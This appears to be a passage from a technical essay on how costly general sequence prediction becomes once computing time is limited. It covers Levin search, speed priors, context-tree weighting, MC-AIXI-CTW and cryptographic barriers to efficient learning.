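Someone who finds any fixed limit on running time arbitrary can instead derive the limit from a set of axioms. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, design a learner that derives one theorem from its axioms for each bit of data. Some of these theorems state that a particular function returns an answer for every input. After n bits, the learner evaluates each of the functions covered by these theorems at n, and the largest value becomes the number of steps it allows every program of up to n bits. It suspends any program that runs out of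 time and may readmit it later, but halves the program's weight at each readmission.

They prove that this learner can learn a sequence if some program for the sequence has a running time below a function that the axioms prove always returns an answer. Stronger axioms therefore let it learn sequences that take longer to compute. RCA₀, the weakest of the five axiom systems they discuss, covers every running time computable with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. It doesn't cover the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, covers the Ackermann function but not the Goodstein function, which grows even faster.

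These axiom systems fit on a page or two, so the learner stays short even when its time limit is far beyond what is physically possible. Putnam's argument still produces a sequence that the learner fails to predict, but computing that sequence takes longer than any computation the learner's axioms can prove will finish.

Zimmermann and Cremers then consider a learner and an environment that run side by side. If the environment spends at most some fixed average number of steps on each bit, RCA₀ is enough to learn everything it produces. They also describe how to bring any environment into this class by making the passing of time part of the data. The environment sends 00 as a clock signal while it is computing, and sends 10 or 11 when it has a real bit. This removes the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction, which came from not knowing how long the environment had spent on its next bit.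 An adversary also loses its advantage, because it has to send clock signals while it works out the predictor's next guess, and by the time it has the answer, the predictor is guessing a later bit.

The real world seems closer to this picture than to Legg's, since time also passes for the learner while the world produces the next observation. However, the fixed number of steps can be enormous. For example, the air goes through a vast number of molecular collisions between two readings of a barometer. Zimmermann and Cremers leave efficiency to future research.

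### What the theorem means for a simple core

Legg's theorem rules out a short computable algorithm that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity, however slow the sequence is to compute. Byrnes and Sutton think only that a short algorithm can learn the things people learn, which come from processes that finish in time for people to observe them. The theorem allows a short predictor to learn all such things, even if the time limit is set far longer than those processes need.

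Legg's bound also does little to rule out designs that are short only compared with what they learn. If a brain's learning algorithm took ten million bits to describe, the bound would still allow it to learn every sequence in Cₙ for n up to about ten million.

A capable mind or AI system can get its complexity from the data, like the million-bit block in Legg's second example, even if sceptics are right that any such system will be complex.

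The sceptics have a better argument if they include running time. Legg notes that his proof works for any measure under which flipping one bit adds little complexity, including measures that combine a program's length with its speed. By a combined measure, a very powerful predictor has to be long or slow, which leaves the question of how slow a short one has to be.

The inversion argument gives only a weak lower bound on the computation a short predictor needs. Suppose we want to learn every sequence whose first n bits take at most n³ steps to compute. A short predictor that spends n² steps on its nth guess will fail, because computing and inverting its first n guesses takes only about n³/3 steps, so the inverted sequence belongs to the class. If it spends n⁴ steps per guess, the inverted sequence takes about n⁵/5 steps and falls outside the class. Legg's proof therefore leaves open whether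 a short predictor could learn the whole class in n⁴ steps per guess, which would count as efficient, or would need something like 2ⁿ.

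## What general search costs once time is limited

The best-known computable methods that search through all programs are short and general, but far from efficient. Unlike Solomonoff induction, they finish, but the time they need at least doubles with each extra bit in the right program or in a proof about it.

### Levin search

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, solves problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, it is hard to see which two whole numbers multiply to 8,051, but easy to check that 83 and 97 do. The method runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the time, and checks whatever the programs print until it finds a right answer. If a program of l bits finds an answer in t steps, including the time to check it, the whole search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps, because that program gets one step in every 2ˡ. Hutter (2002) explains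 this bound in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

A learner can use Levin search to look for a program that prints the data seen so far, because the output is easy to check against the data. The search favours programs with a low value of l + log₂ t, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time in steps, so one extra bit of length counts as much as a doubling of the running time. A 50-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps ranks ahead of a 30-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, although Solomonoff induction would give the shorter program about a million times the weight.

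If the right program is 30 bits long and takes a million steps, the bound is about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take a millisecond on a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second. If the program is 100 bits long, the same machine could need 40 billion years.

The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem. Suppose someone discovers a method that solves all easily checked problems in polynomial time, with a program of 1,000 bits. Levin search already runs that program, so it is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times slower and also takes polynomial time. Hutter uses the same reasoning to compare two versions of universal search. The cruder version runs the better one among its programs, so it is slower by at most a large constant factor. If any short, efficient method for easily checked problems exists, we can already write down one that is general, simple and efficient by the polynomial standard. It would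 be useless, however, because it could take 10³⁰¹ times as long as the 1,000-bit program.

### The fastest and shortest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the huge factor with a huge constant. It starts from an exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides its time among three processes. The first gets 10% of the time and searches all possible proofs for ones showing that some program always gives the same answer as the specification within a stated time bound. The second, also with 10%, calculates these time bounds for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound found so far. Each time an attempt runs out of steps, this process doubles the limit and tries again, switching to a program with a lower bound if one has been found.

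For any program p that provably solves the problem within a time bound t, Hutter proves that

total time ≤ 5t + d × (time to calculate t) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The usual method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps, and mathematicians know another that takes on the order of n^2.81. There may be an undiscovered method that needs only n² log n steps or so. If there is, and if it has the required proof, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long on large tables, without anyone having to discover the method first.

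The constant c is at least of the order of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the proof in bits. For a 1,000-bit proof, c is more than 10³⁰³ steps. Such a proof would be only 125 characters long, which is very short for a proof that an algorithm is correct and fast. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants tremendous and suggests reading the paper as a warning about the notation computer scientists use to omit constants.

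The theorem implies that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it. Hutter's algorithm consists of the function's specification and a fixed amount of code. A longer program may save a finite number of steps, but it can't improve the rate at which the running time grows. So on inputs large enough to make 10³⁰³ steps negligible, gaining speed doesn't require giving up simplicity.

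The theorem also requires an exact specification, and Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Predicting an unknown source is poorly specified until someone chooses a prior.

AIXItl, the computable variant of the agent AIXI, chooses its actions by exhaustive search. As *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* outlines the idea, the agent runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps in each cycle of action and observation, then takes the best output. The aim is to do at least as well as any program within those limits. A program could print an inflated estimate of the reward its action will bring, so AIXItl compares only estimates that provably don't exceed the true value. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, AIXItl searches for these proofs once, at the start, and the search takes on the order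 of P² × 2ᴾ steps for proofs of up to P bits.

After that, each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps. If t is a million, a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 19 minutes for each action with l = 50, and about 13 days with l = 60.

### Priors that penalise slow programs

Levin search returns a single program, while Solomonoff induction averages over many, which protects against an unlucky choice of program. A speed prior also averages over programs but penalizes running time. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He wanted the total probability of all strings that no program can compute within t steps to be at most proportional to 1/t.

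His definition uses a search that runs in phases. In phase i, every program of l ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−l) steps. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* argues that each phase should get half the probability of the previous one because it takes roughly twice as long. Within a phase, shorter programs count for more, as in the universal prior. A program of l bits that takes t steps to print the data then contributes about 2^(−2l)/t.

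*The New AI* reports that a computable method based on the speed prior predicts nearly optimally, but only for data whose true distribution that prior dominates. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proved the first guarantees for other data and introduced a variant in which each program contributes 2⁻ˡ/t, its weight in the universal prior divided by its running time.

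Accounting for time hardly increases the amount of data these predictors need. The dominance argument from Solomonoff induction applies almost unchanged to the variant. If a program of l bits prints the true sequence in t steps, the total log loss is at most l + log₂ t bits. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps to print n bits, the bound after a million bits of data is about 1,040, compared with 1,000 for Solomonoff induction. Schmidhuber's prior penalises length twice, so its bound is about 2,040 plus a constant.

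Computing the predictions is much harder. In the table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time program generates the sequence or estimates the source's probabilities to within a constant factor.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|
| Time on arbitrary data of n bits | at most exponential in n | at most doubly exponential in n |
| Time on a fast deterministic sequence | polynomial in n | at most exponential in a power of n |
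| Wrong guesses on such a sequence | of the order of log n | of the order of log n |
| Extra errors on a fast random source | unknown | of the order of √(n log n) |

Doubly exponential time is far worse than exponential time. To approximate Schmidhuber's prior for 20 bits of arbitrary data, the method of Filan and colleagues needs about 40 phases, or roughly 10¹⁴ steps, ignoring smaller terms. The variant gives so much weight to long programs that the method might need millions of phases, each twice as long as the last.

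But that extra weight lets the variant learn random sources. In these theories, the coin flips that a program reads count towards its length. For 1,000 fair flips, the variant assigns the data a probability not much below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is the best any predictor can achieve on average. Schmidhuber's prior, with its doubled penalty, guarantees only about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Filan and colleagues suspect that this prior learns random sources less well than the variant, but they have not proved it.

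No program can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, Putnam's construction would also run in polynomial time and generate a sequence on which the predictor gets every bit wrong. But no such sequence can exist, because both priors make only about log n errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. This argument relies on no unproved assumptions and applies to any predictor with a similar error bound.

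Schmidhuber's prior still takes only polynomial time on any fast sequence. This is possible because the predictor can take longer on harder data, such as the sequence made by inverting its own predictions.

This comes close to a short, general and efficient learner, at least for deterministic sequences. However, the computation is polynomial only in the length of the data. It also includes a factor of about 2²ˡ, where l is the length of the program that generates the sequence. This factor is about 10¹² for a 20-bit program and about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit program. An efficient learner would need time that is polynomial in l as well.

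### How far exhaustive search reaches

The largest AI training runs indicate roughly how far exhaustive search could get on real hardware. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which uses figures from the research institute Epoch AI, the largest publicly known run as of September 2025 trained xAI's language model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that this run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 2⁸⁹.

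If testing a program took one operation, the same amount of computation could test all programs of up to about 89 bits. That is about 11 bytes, enough to store the word "Solomonoff". If each program had to run for a million steps, the limit would drop to about 69 bits.

Developers often keep such figures secret, so the true record may be higher, but a run 1,000 times larger would let exhaustive search reach programs only ten bits longer. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the length of program that exhaustive search can reach grows by 2.3 bits a year, or just under three bytes in a decade.

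### Ways to shorten the search

Levin search still works if we divide the time among programs differently. If the right program gets a share s of the time, the search takes at most 1/s times as long as running that program and checking its answer. A faster search therefore has to give larger shares to the programs that turn out to be right.

A learner can shorten its search by reusing earlier solutions. Suppose a program that solves a new problem takes 120 bits to write from scratch, but 80 of those bits form a routine that the learner found on an earlier problem. If the learner has stored 1,000 routines, it can point to any one in ten bits. The new program then takes 50 bits, and the search is 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, times faster. If none of the stored routines helps, a learner that reserves half its time for programs without them loses only a factor of two. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem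 Solver* extends Levin search to a series of problems in this way, and Filan and colleagues list it among the theory's practical offshoots.

A better programming language has a similar effect. A program of 20 instructions takes 160 bits if each instruction takes eight bits, but only 100 if the instructions it uses have five-bit codes. But there are only 32 five-bit codes, so other instructions need longer ones, and programs that use them become harder to find.

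A learned proposal can change the shares for each new problem. A model, such as a neural network, is trained on earlier problems. Given the new problem, it assigns a probability to each candidate program, and the search uses these probabilities as shares. If the right program gets a probability of one in a million, the search takes at most a million times as long as running that program, even if the program is a million bits long.

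These gains can be enormous, and they probably explain why people and machines find programs much longer than 11 bytes. But producing the library, the language or the trained model takes time and data too. Each also favours some programs at the expense of others, because the programs' shares can't add up to more than 1. It therefore helps only if new problems resemble the old ones.

### Mixing over suffix trees

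A learner can also save time by giving up some generality. Filan and colleagues compare speed priors with a predictor that Vladimir Vovk described in 1989, which runs in polynomial time. Its designer chooses in advance a fixed polynomial limit on running time and a limit on program length that grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the length limit is 2 log₂ n bits, there are about n² candidate programs after n bits of data, or a trillion after a million bits. The predictor can't learn a source that exceeds either limit.

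Context-tree weighting, a method from 1995, covers a narrower class of hypotheses with much less computation. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, in which the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the prediction depends on the last bit and, if that bit is a 0, also on the bit before it. If the last two bits are 10, the next bit has a probability of 0.3 of being a 1.

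The number of possible trees grows very quickly with their depth, which is the maximum number of previous bits they use. There are 26 trees of depth up to three and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth up to ten. Context-tree weighting calculates the exact weighted average of all their predictions, and for depth D it updates only about D + 1 numbers for each new bit.

It does this with a single full tree that has a node for every context, meaning every string of up to D preceding bits. Each node counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability of another one as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), a close relative of Laplace's rule. These estimates multiply to give the node's own probability for all the bits that followed its context. At the deepest nodes, the mixture is simply this probability. At every other node,

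mixture = ½ × own probability + ½ × (mixture at one child × mixture at the other child).

The first half represents all trees that stop at this node, and the second half represents those that look back at least one bit further. Multiplying out the formula at the top of the tree yields one term for each suffix tree. Each term's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe the tree's shape, so simple trees get more weight, as short programs do in the universal prior. Updates are fast because a new bit affects only the nodes on one path from top to bottom.

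With depth one there are only two trees: one ignores the previous bit, and the other keeps separate counts for each value of it. In the example data 01010, the first bit serves only as context. The first tree counts two zeros and two ones, and gives the last four bits a probability of 3/128. The second counts two ones after a 0 and two zeros after a 1. It gives each pair a probability of 3/8, so the probability of all four bits is 9/64. The trees began with equal weights, so the second now has 6/7 of the total. The mixture gives a probability of 11/14, or about 0.79, that the next bit is a 1.

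The method fails when the relevant information lies too far back. For example, a very short program can print a sequence with a 1 at every position that is a perfect square and a 0 everywhere else. But after about position 2,400, the squares are so far apart that the 96 bits before each 1 are all zeros. The 96 bits before many of the 0s are also all zeros, so a tree of depth 96 can never learn where the next 1 will be.

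### An approximation of AIXI on a workstation

Veness and colleagues used context-tree weighting to build MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over suffix trees that also takes the agent's actions into account.

MC-AIXI-CTW also has to simplify the planning. AIXI considers every possible future up to some final step. In a small maze with four actions and 16 possible observations, there are 64⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, combinations of actions and observations over eight steps, before counting rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples between 250 and 25,000 futures from its model for each action, depending on the task, and spends more of the samples on actions that have looked promising. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, had already succeeded in computer Go.

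The agent started each task without knowing the rules. In the one-dimensional maze, it had to find the third of four cells when all the cells looked the same. In the tiger problem, it had to choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger (−100 points) and the other gold (+10). It could also listen for the tiger, which lost it one point and gave the correct location 85% of the time. In the extended version, it had to listen sitting down, then stand up before opening a door. The rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeated rock after winning with it, and the noughts-and-crosses opponent moved at random. Kuhn poker uses only three cards.

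The table shows what MC-AIXI-CTW needed to reach optimal or nearly optimal play on an ordinary workstation of the time. A cycle is one action followed by one observation and reward.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
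| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two competing general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all of these tasks where a comparison was possible. Veness and colleagues also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when chasing them would have increased its reward.

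In 2009 these results showed that AIXI could inspire a working program, but they are less encouraging about generality. Although the same code learned all the tasks, the tasks were tiny, and half a million moves is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses. Veness and colleagues wrote that expecting the agent to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic, because a suffix tree large enough to predict them would need too much experience. They also had to make the agent take random actions while it learned, because planning its exploration properly, as AIXI does, took too much computation.

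### Predicting highly repetitive sequences

If a suffix tree of fixed depth predicts every bit of a sequence with certainty, the sequence must eventually repeat in a cycle, because there are only finitely many contexts. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) considers a richer class of deterministic sequences that a program can still learn quickly. It starts from the idea that many kinds of real data are hierarchical, with large parts made of smaller parts that recur.

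A straight-line program describes a string with rules that each join earlier strings together. The Fibonacci word, for example, begins with the strings 0 and 01, and each later string is the previous one followed by the one before that, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. About 30 rules produce more than a million bits, and the sequence never settles into a cycle.

A learner doesn't need to find the smallest set of rules. LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s, reads the data from left to right and splits them into pieces. Each piece is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something that began earlier. For example, it splits "abracadabra" into a, b, r, a, c, a, d and abra. The number of pieces, m, is always smaller than the size of the smallest straight-line program, so a learner that does well when m is small also does well on hierarchical data.

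Kosoy's predictor finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and counts the symbol that followed each one as a vote for the next symbol. After "abracada", the current piece is "a", and its three earlier occurrences give one vote each to b, c and d. If the next symbol is b, only the first occurrence still matches, and it correctly predicts the r and a that complete "abracadabra". When no earlier occurrence matches, the predictor starts a new piece.

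Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining places. In a sequence of n symbols, there are fewer than n places at the start of each piece, so the predictor makes at most one mistake on the piece's first symbol and at most log₂ n on the rest. Over m pieces, the total is at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes, or about 630 for a million symbols in 30 pieces.

The predictor stores only the pieces, which takes on the order of m log n bits, and it can count the votes without unpacking them. Its time per symbol is polynomial in the size of this compressed record. If m grows no faster than some power of log n, as it does for the Fibonacci word, the total running time is nearly proportional to n. The algorithm is simple and efficient, and it is general within highly repetitive sequences. For hierarchical data, the number of mistakes is roughly proportional to the complexity of the pattern, which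 is unusually close to the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction attractive.

Kosoy also shows when such a guarantee is possible for other measures of complexity, if we ignore computing time. The number of bits needed to single out one string of complexity at most m must be roughly proportional to m, apart from logarithmic factors. A predictor can then list all simple strings that fit the data and follow the majority, but the list may be exponentially long. Her contribution is to avoid the list for one natural measure, using the fact that a copy must come from one of at most n places.

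A short program can also produce data that hardly repeat. For example, a short program can quickly calculate the binary digits of π, which look like coin flips as far as anyone can tell. Kosoy's predictor would presumably get about half of the digits wrong, however many it had seen, whereas Solomonoff induction would make at most about as many wrong guesses in total as the program has bits.

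## How cryptography limits efficient general learning

Kosoy's predictor would fail to predict the digits of π, but a programmer could fix this by adding a routine that recognises π. That fix doesn't work for ciphers. Many ciphers expand a short secret key into a long stream of bits that looks random, then combine the stream with the message. A 128-bit key allows 2¹²⁸ possible streams, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so nobody could write a routine for each one.

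Solomonoff induction learns to predict such a stream. If the cipher's code takes 5,000 bits on the reference machine, the code and the key together make a program of about 5,130 bits. The predictor therefore makes at most about 5,130 wrong guesses, ignoring the usual constant, even if the stream runs for a trillion bits.

On a real computer, by contrast, no published method can feasibly predict the next bit of a good modern cipher's output noticeably better than a coin flip, even if the learner already has the cipher's code and needs only the key. A few hundred bits of the stream almost certainly fit only one key, but a machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all.

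An efficient general learner would have to avoid the exponential time that exhaustive search takes, and ciphers are the main reason to think this is impossible. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every key but hardly slows the cipher.

### One-way and pseudorandom functions

Cryptographers state this more generally, without relying on a particular cipher, in terms of one-way functions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. More precisely, a program can compute it in polynomial time, but any polynomial-time program given the output for a random input has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplication of two large primes is a standard candidate, because computers multiply 1,000-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method recovers the primes from the product in a feasible time.

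A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and quickly returns a bit. Someone without the key can ask for the bits at any inputs they like, but they can't tell in polynomial time whether the answers come from the function or from a huge table of coin flips. A pseudorandom generator is similar, but stretches a short random key into a longer stream, as the cipher does.

Theorists have proved that if one of these three things exists, so do the other two. Nobody has proved that any of them exists.

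### Using a learner to break a pseudorandom function

The patterns to be learned are small circuits. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and it is small if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the number of input bits. Small circuits can compute anything a fast program can compute on inputs of a fixed length, including a pseudorandom function with its key built into the wiring.

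An efficient learner would see random inputs, each labeled 0 or 1 by an unknown small circuit, and predict the label of a new input. It could fail on some circuits, as long as it did slightly better than chance on average for every fast random procedure that might choose the circuit.

Goldberg and colleagues show that such a learner would break every pseudorandom function. Suppose a box contains either a pseudorandom function with a random 128-bit key or a table with one coin flip for each 128-bit input. We give the learner a million random inputs with their labels from the box. Then we choose one more random input and check the learner's prediction of its label against the box.

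If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the labels come from a small circuit, and the learner predicts the new one correctly, say, 51% of the time. With coin flips, the new label is independent of the million labels the learner has seen, so the learner is right 50% of the time. (The chance that the new input is one of the million is about 3 × 10⁻³³.) This one-percentage-point difference is enough to contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function. If the learner does equally well with every key, 100,000 repetitions would produce about 51,000 correct predictions with the function and 50,000 with coin flips, give or take about 160.

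If one-way functions exist, no efficient general learner exists. The proof uses only the learner's predictions and assumes nothing about how the learner makes them, so it applies to program search, neural networks and methods not yet invented.

The obstacle is the computing time needed to find a key that fits the data, since a modest amount of data would be enough. A theorem in the survey by Goldberg and colleagues implies that, with a probability of at least 99%, any 128-bit key that fits about 9,300 labelled examples is right on at least 99% of new inputs. This is because there are only about e⁸⁹ possible keys, and each key that mislabels more than 1% of inputs has a chance of at most e⁻⁹³ of fitting all the examples.

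A longer learner would not resolve the conflict between generality and efficiency either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of pseudorandomness that allows an attacker to have built-in advice of any polynomial length. If functions that meet this stricter definition exist, a learner with a huge library of tools fails just as a short one does, because someone can choose the key after the library is finished.

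All efficient learners would fail on a single pseudorandom function, including those that run for far longer than the function takes to compute. Putnam's and Legg's arguments are weaker, because they show only that a slow predictor fails on a sequence that is equally slow to compute.

### Five learning goals

Someone might hope to avoid this result by choosing a different kind of learning. Goldberg and colleagues compare five goals, which they call "learning paradises". Each requires the learner to run in time polynomial in the problem's size, which includes the size of the unknown program or circuit.

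| Goal | What the learner receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The start of a sequence from an unknown, fast, randomised program | Produce the next block with nearly the right probabilities, at most positions |
| Distribution learning | Independent samples from a program of this kind | Build a sampler with nearly the same probabilities |
| Agnostic learning | Examples whose labels may be noisy | Predict new labels almost as well as the best small circuit |
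| PAC (probably approximately correct) learning | Examples with labels from a small circuit, plus the label of any input it asks about | Predict nearly all new labels |
| Heuristic learning | Random examples with labels from a small circuit that a fast procedure chose at random | Beat chance slightly, on average over circuits |

Extrapolation is the most demanding goal and the closest to Solomonoff induction. If we could achieve it, we could achieve all the others.

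An extrapolator can learn distributions because independent samples also form a sequence. Suppose a program draws random faces. A slightly longer program could run it 1,000 times and print the faces one after another. The faces are independent, so the right prediction for the next one is another random face. An extrapolator given some of the faces as past data will therefore draw new ones.

Turning a distribution learner into an agnostic learner takes more work. For spam detection, a distribution learner can build a program that generates random emails with their labels, but we need the label of a particular email. We could get it by running the generator backwards to find coin flips that would have produced this email, and then checking which label they produce. Inverting a program like this would be infeasible in general if one-way functions existed. However, a distribution learner would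 break pseudorandom functions, by much the same test as above, so one-way functions could not exist and the inversion would be feasible.

PAC learning is the special case of agnostic learning in which some small circuit gets every label right. An agnostic learner can do PAC learning without asking about any inputs.

A PAC learner may rely on such questions, but a heuristic learner isn't allowed to ask any. Goldberg and colleagues get around this with a 1993 argument by Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton. If a PAC learner existed, it would break every pseudorandom function, since we can pass its questions on to the box, so there would be no pseudorandom generators either. Suppose a program chooses a small circuit at random and prints 1,000 random inputs followed by their labels. If choosing the circuit takes fewer than 1,000 coin flips, the program prints more bits than it uses. Since it can't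 be a pseudorandom generator, some efficient test can tell its output from coin flips.

We then replace the labels with coin flips, one at a time. By the end, the test accepts the data noticeably more or less often than at the start, so some of the replacements must have changed the acceptance rate. At those positions, the test accepts right and wrong labels at different rates, so we can use it to predict the label. If the overall difference is ten percentage points, the predictor is right at least 50.005% of the time on average. This tiny advantage is enough for heuristic learning, and the predictor makes no queries.

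Since one-way functions rule out even heuristic learning, they rule out all five goals.

### Impagliazzo's worlds

Whether one-way functions exist depends on how hard it is to solve problems whose answers are easy to check. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP, and they call the class that programs can solve in polynomial time P. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds we might live in. Impagliazzo illustrates them with Professor Grouse, a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to present the answer to the class afterwards.

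In Algorithmica, a hypothetical world where P equals NP, computers could efficiently solve any problem whose answer they can efficiently check. Learning would be easy too, because a computer could find the simplest program that fits a set of examples. It could learn English grammar from enough correct and incorrect sentences, if people use a simple algorithm to tell them apart. But the same method could learn to imitate any secret code from a few messages and their encrypted versions, so cryptography would be impossible.

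In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might spend a week looking for a problem that takes Gauss a day to solve. According to Goldberg and colleagues, all five learning goals would be achievable in this world.

In Pessiland, it is easy to produce hard problems, but not together with their answers. Grouse can give Gauss problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. There are no one-way functions, because anyone who had one could produce a hard problem with a known answer by choosing an input, computing the output, and asking Gauss to find an input that gives that output. Impagliazzo points out that some surprisingly general learning would still be possible in Pessiland, such as learning to imitate an unknown algorithm from examples of its inputs and outputs.

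One-way functions exist in the two remaining worlds, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Strangers can agree on a secret over a public line only in Cryptomania. This difference doesn't matter for general learning, because an efficient learner can't achieve any of the five goals in either world.

Whether efficient general learning algorithms exist therefore depends in large part on whether one-way functions exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) recounts Impagliazzo and Levin's result that one version of extrapolation, universal extrapolation, is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. It is still unclear exactly where each of the five goals belongs between Heuristica and Pessiland.

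Nobody knows for certain whether one-way functions exist, but they probably do, because people have had strong financial and military reasons to break ciphers for decades and the best ciphers have survived. A proof that an efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits would also prove that nearly all modern cryptography is insecure.

### What a narrower class allows

The theorem is about unrestricted small circuits. Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction with the success of machine learning, because practical methods aren't guaranteed to work for all small circuits and aren't known to break ciphers. People can't predict a cipher's output by looking at it either, so the theorem doesn't refute Byrnes's argument from the brain.

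Some restricted classes, such as linear threshold functions, are easy to learn. In these functions, every input bit has a weight, and the label is 1 if the weights of the bits that are on add up to at least some threshold. Each labelled example gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming, a standard technique, finds suitable weights in polynomial time without listing the functions. This works even though there are up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such functions with 100 input bits, far more than there are 128-bit keys. By the same calculation as for keys, about 700,000 examples are enough to learn a function of 100 bits to 99% accuracy with 99% confidence.

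Adding a second layer of threshold functions makes the problem much harder. The resulting circuits resemble small neural networks, and no known algorithm, even on a quantum computer, is guaranteed to learn all of them in substantially less time than it takes to ask for the labels of all 2ⁿ inputs.

Noisy parity is the classic example of a class of very simple rules that seems hard to learn. Each rule has a secret set of input positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. If the secret positions are the first and third, 100 has the label 1 and 101 has the label 0. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) notes that learning the rule is easy without noise. Each example gives an equation, and the secret positions can be found by adding equations together until the unknowns cancel. A number of examples proportional to the length of the input is enough.

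Now suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. When we add equations, we also add their errors. The sum of two labels is right 82% of the time, but the sum of 50 is right only about 50.0007% of the time. With 100 unknowns, the usual method may need to add dozens of equations, which makes its answers barely better than random guesses. We could instead look for the set of positions that disagrees with the fewest labels, but there are about 10³⁰ sets to try.

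Blum, Kalai and Wasserman introduced a faster method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. They divide the input into blocks and add pairs of examples that match on a block, which turns that block into zeros. With five blocks of 20 bits, four rounds leave sums of only 16 examples, and the label of such a sum is right about 51.4% of the time. A majority vote over tens of thousands of suitable sums can then show whether a given position belongs to the secret set. But finding each sum takes about five million examples. For inputs of 1,000 bits, split into seven blocks of about 143 bits, each sum would take more than 10⁴³ examples.

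This method's running time grows roughly like 2 to the power n/log n, only slightly better than exponential. It is still the fastest known, according to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), and several cryptographic systems depend on the unproven assumption that noisy parity is hard.

Part of the difficulty is that a learner that has found all but one of the secret positions still predicts random inputs no better than a coin flip. With a linear threshold function, by contrast, roughly correct weights usually give mostly correct labels, so a learner can improve step by step. Parity is much easier to learn when few positions matter. If the secret set contains three of 1,000 positions, there are only about 166 million sets to check.

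### Whether natural data contain cipher-like patterns

Real data certainly contain some cipher-like material. Finzi and colleagues mention configuration files full of randomly generated access keys and hashes, which are random-looking strings that software computes from other data. This material does little to worsen a learner's performance relative to other efficient learners, since no efficient learner can predict these bits.

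It would be more serious if something we wanted to know were hidden in this way. Natural processes run from cause to result, and nothing guarantees that a learner can work backwards. A class of patterns can also be hard to learn without containing a cipher. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) points out that proving learning is hard requires much less than cryptography does. A cipher has to defeat every attacker with the same way of choosing problems, whereas a class is hard to learn even if each efficient learner fails on a different choice of problems. This makes hard classes more common, though the problems that defeat a particular learner may never come up in practice.

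A good cipher is unusual, however, because its designers deliberately make a nearly correct key as useless as a random one. Nobody designed the weather or the shapes of animals to resist prediction. Languages and trades survive only if each generation can learn them, which should weed out patterns that behave like ciphers. Impagliazzo makes a similar assumption about Heuristica when he presumes that real life would not produce hard problems if producing them required solving intractable ones.

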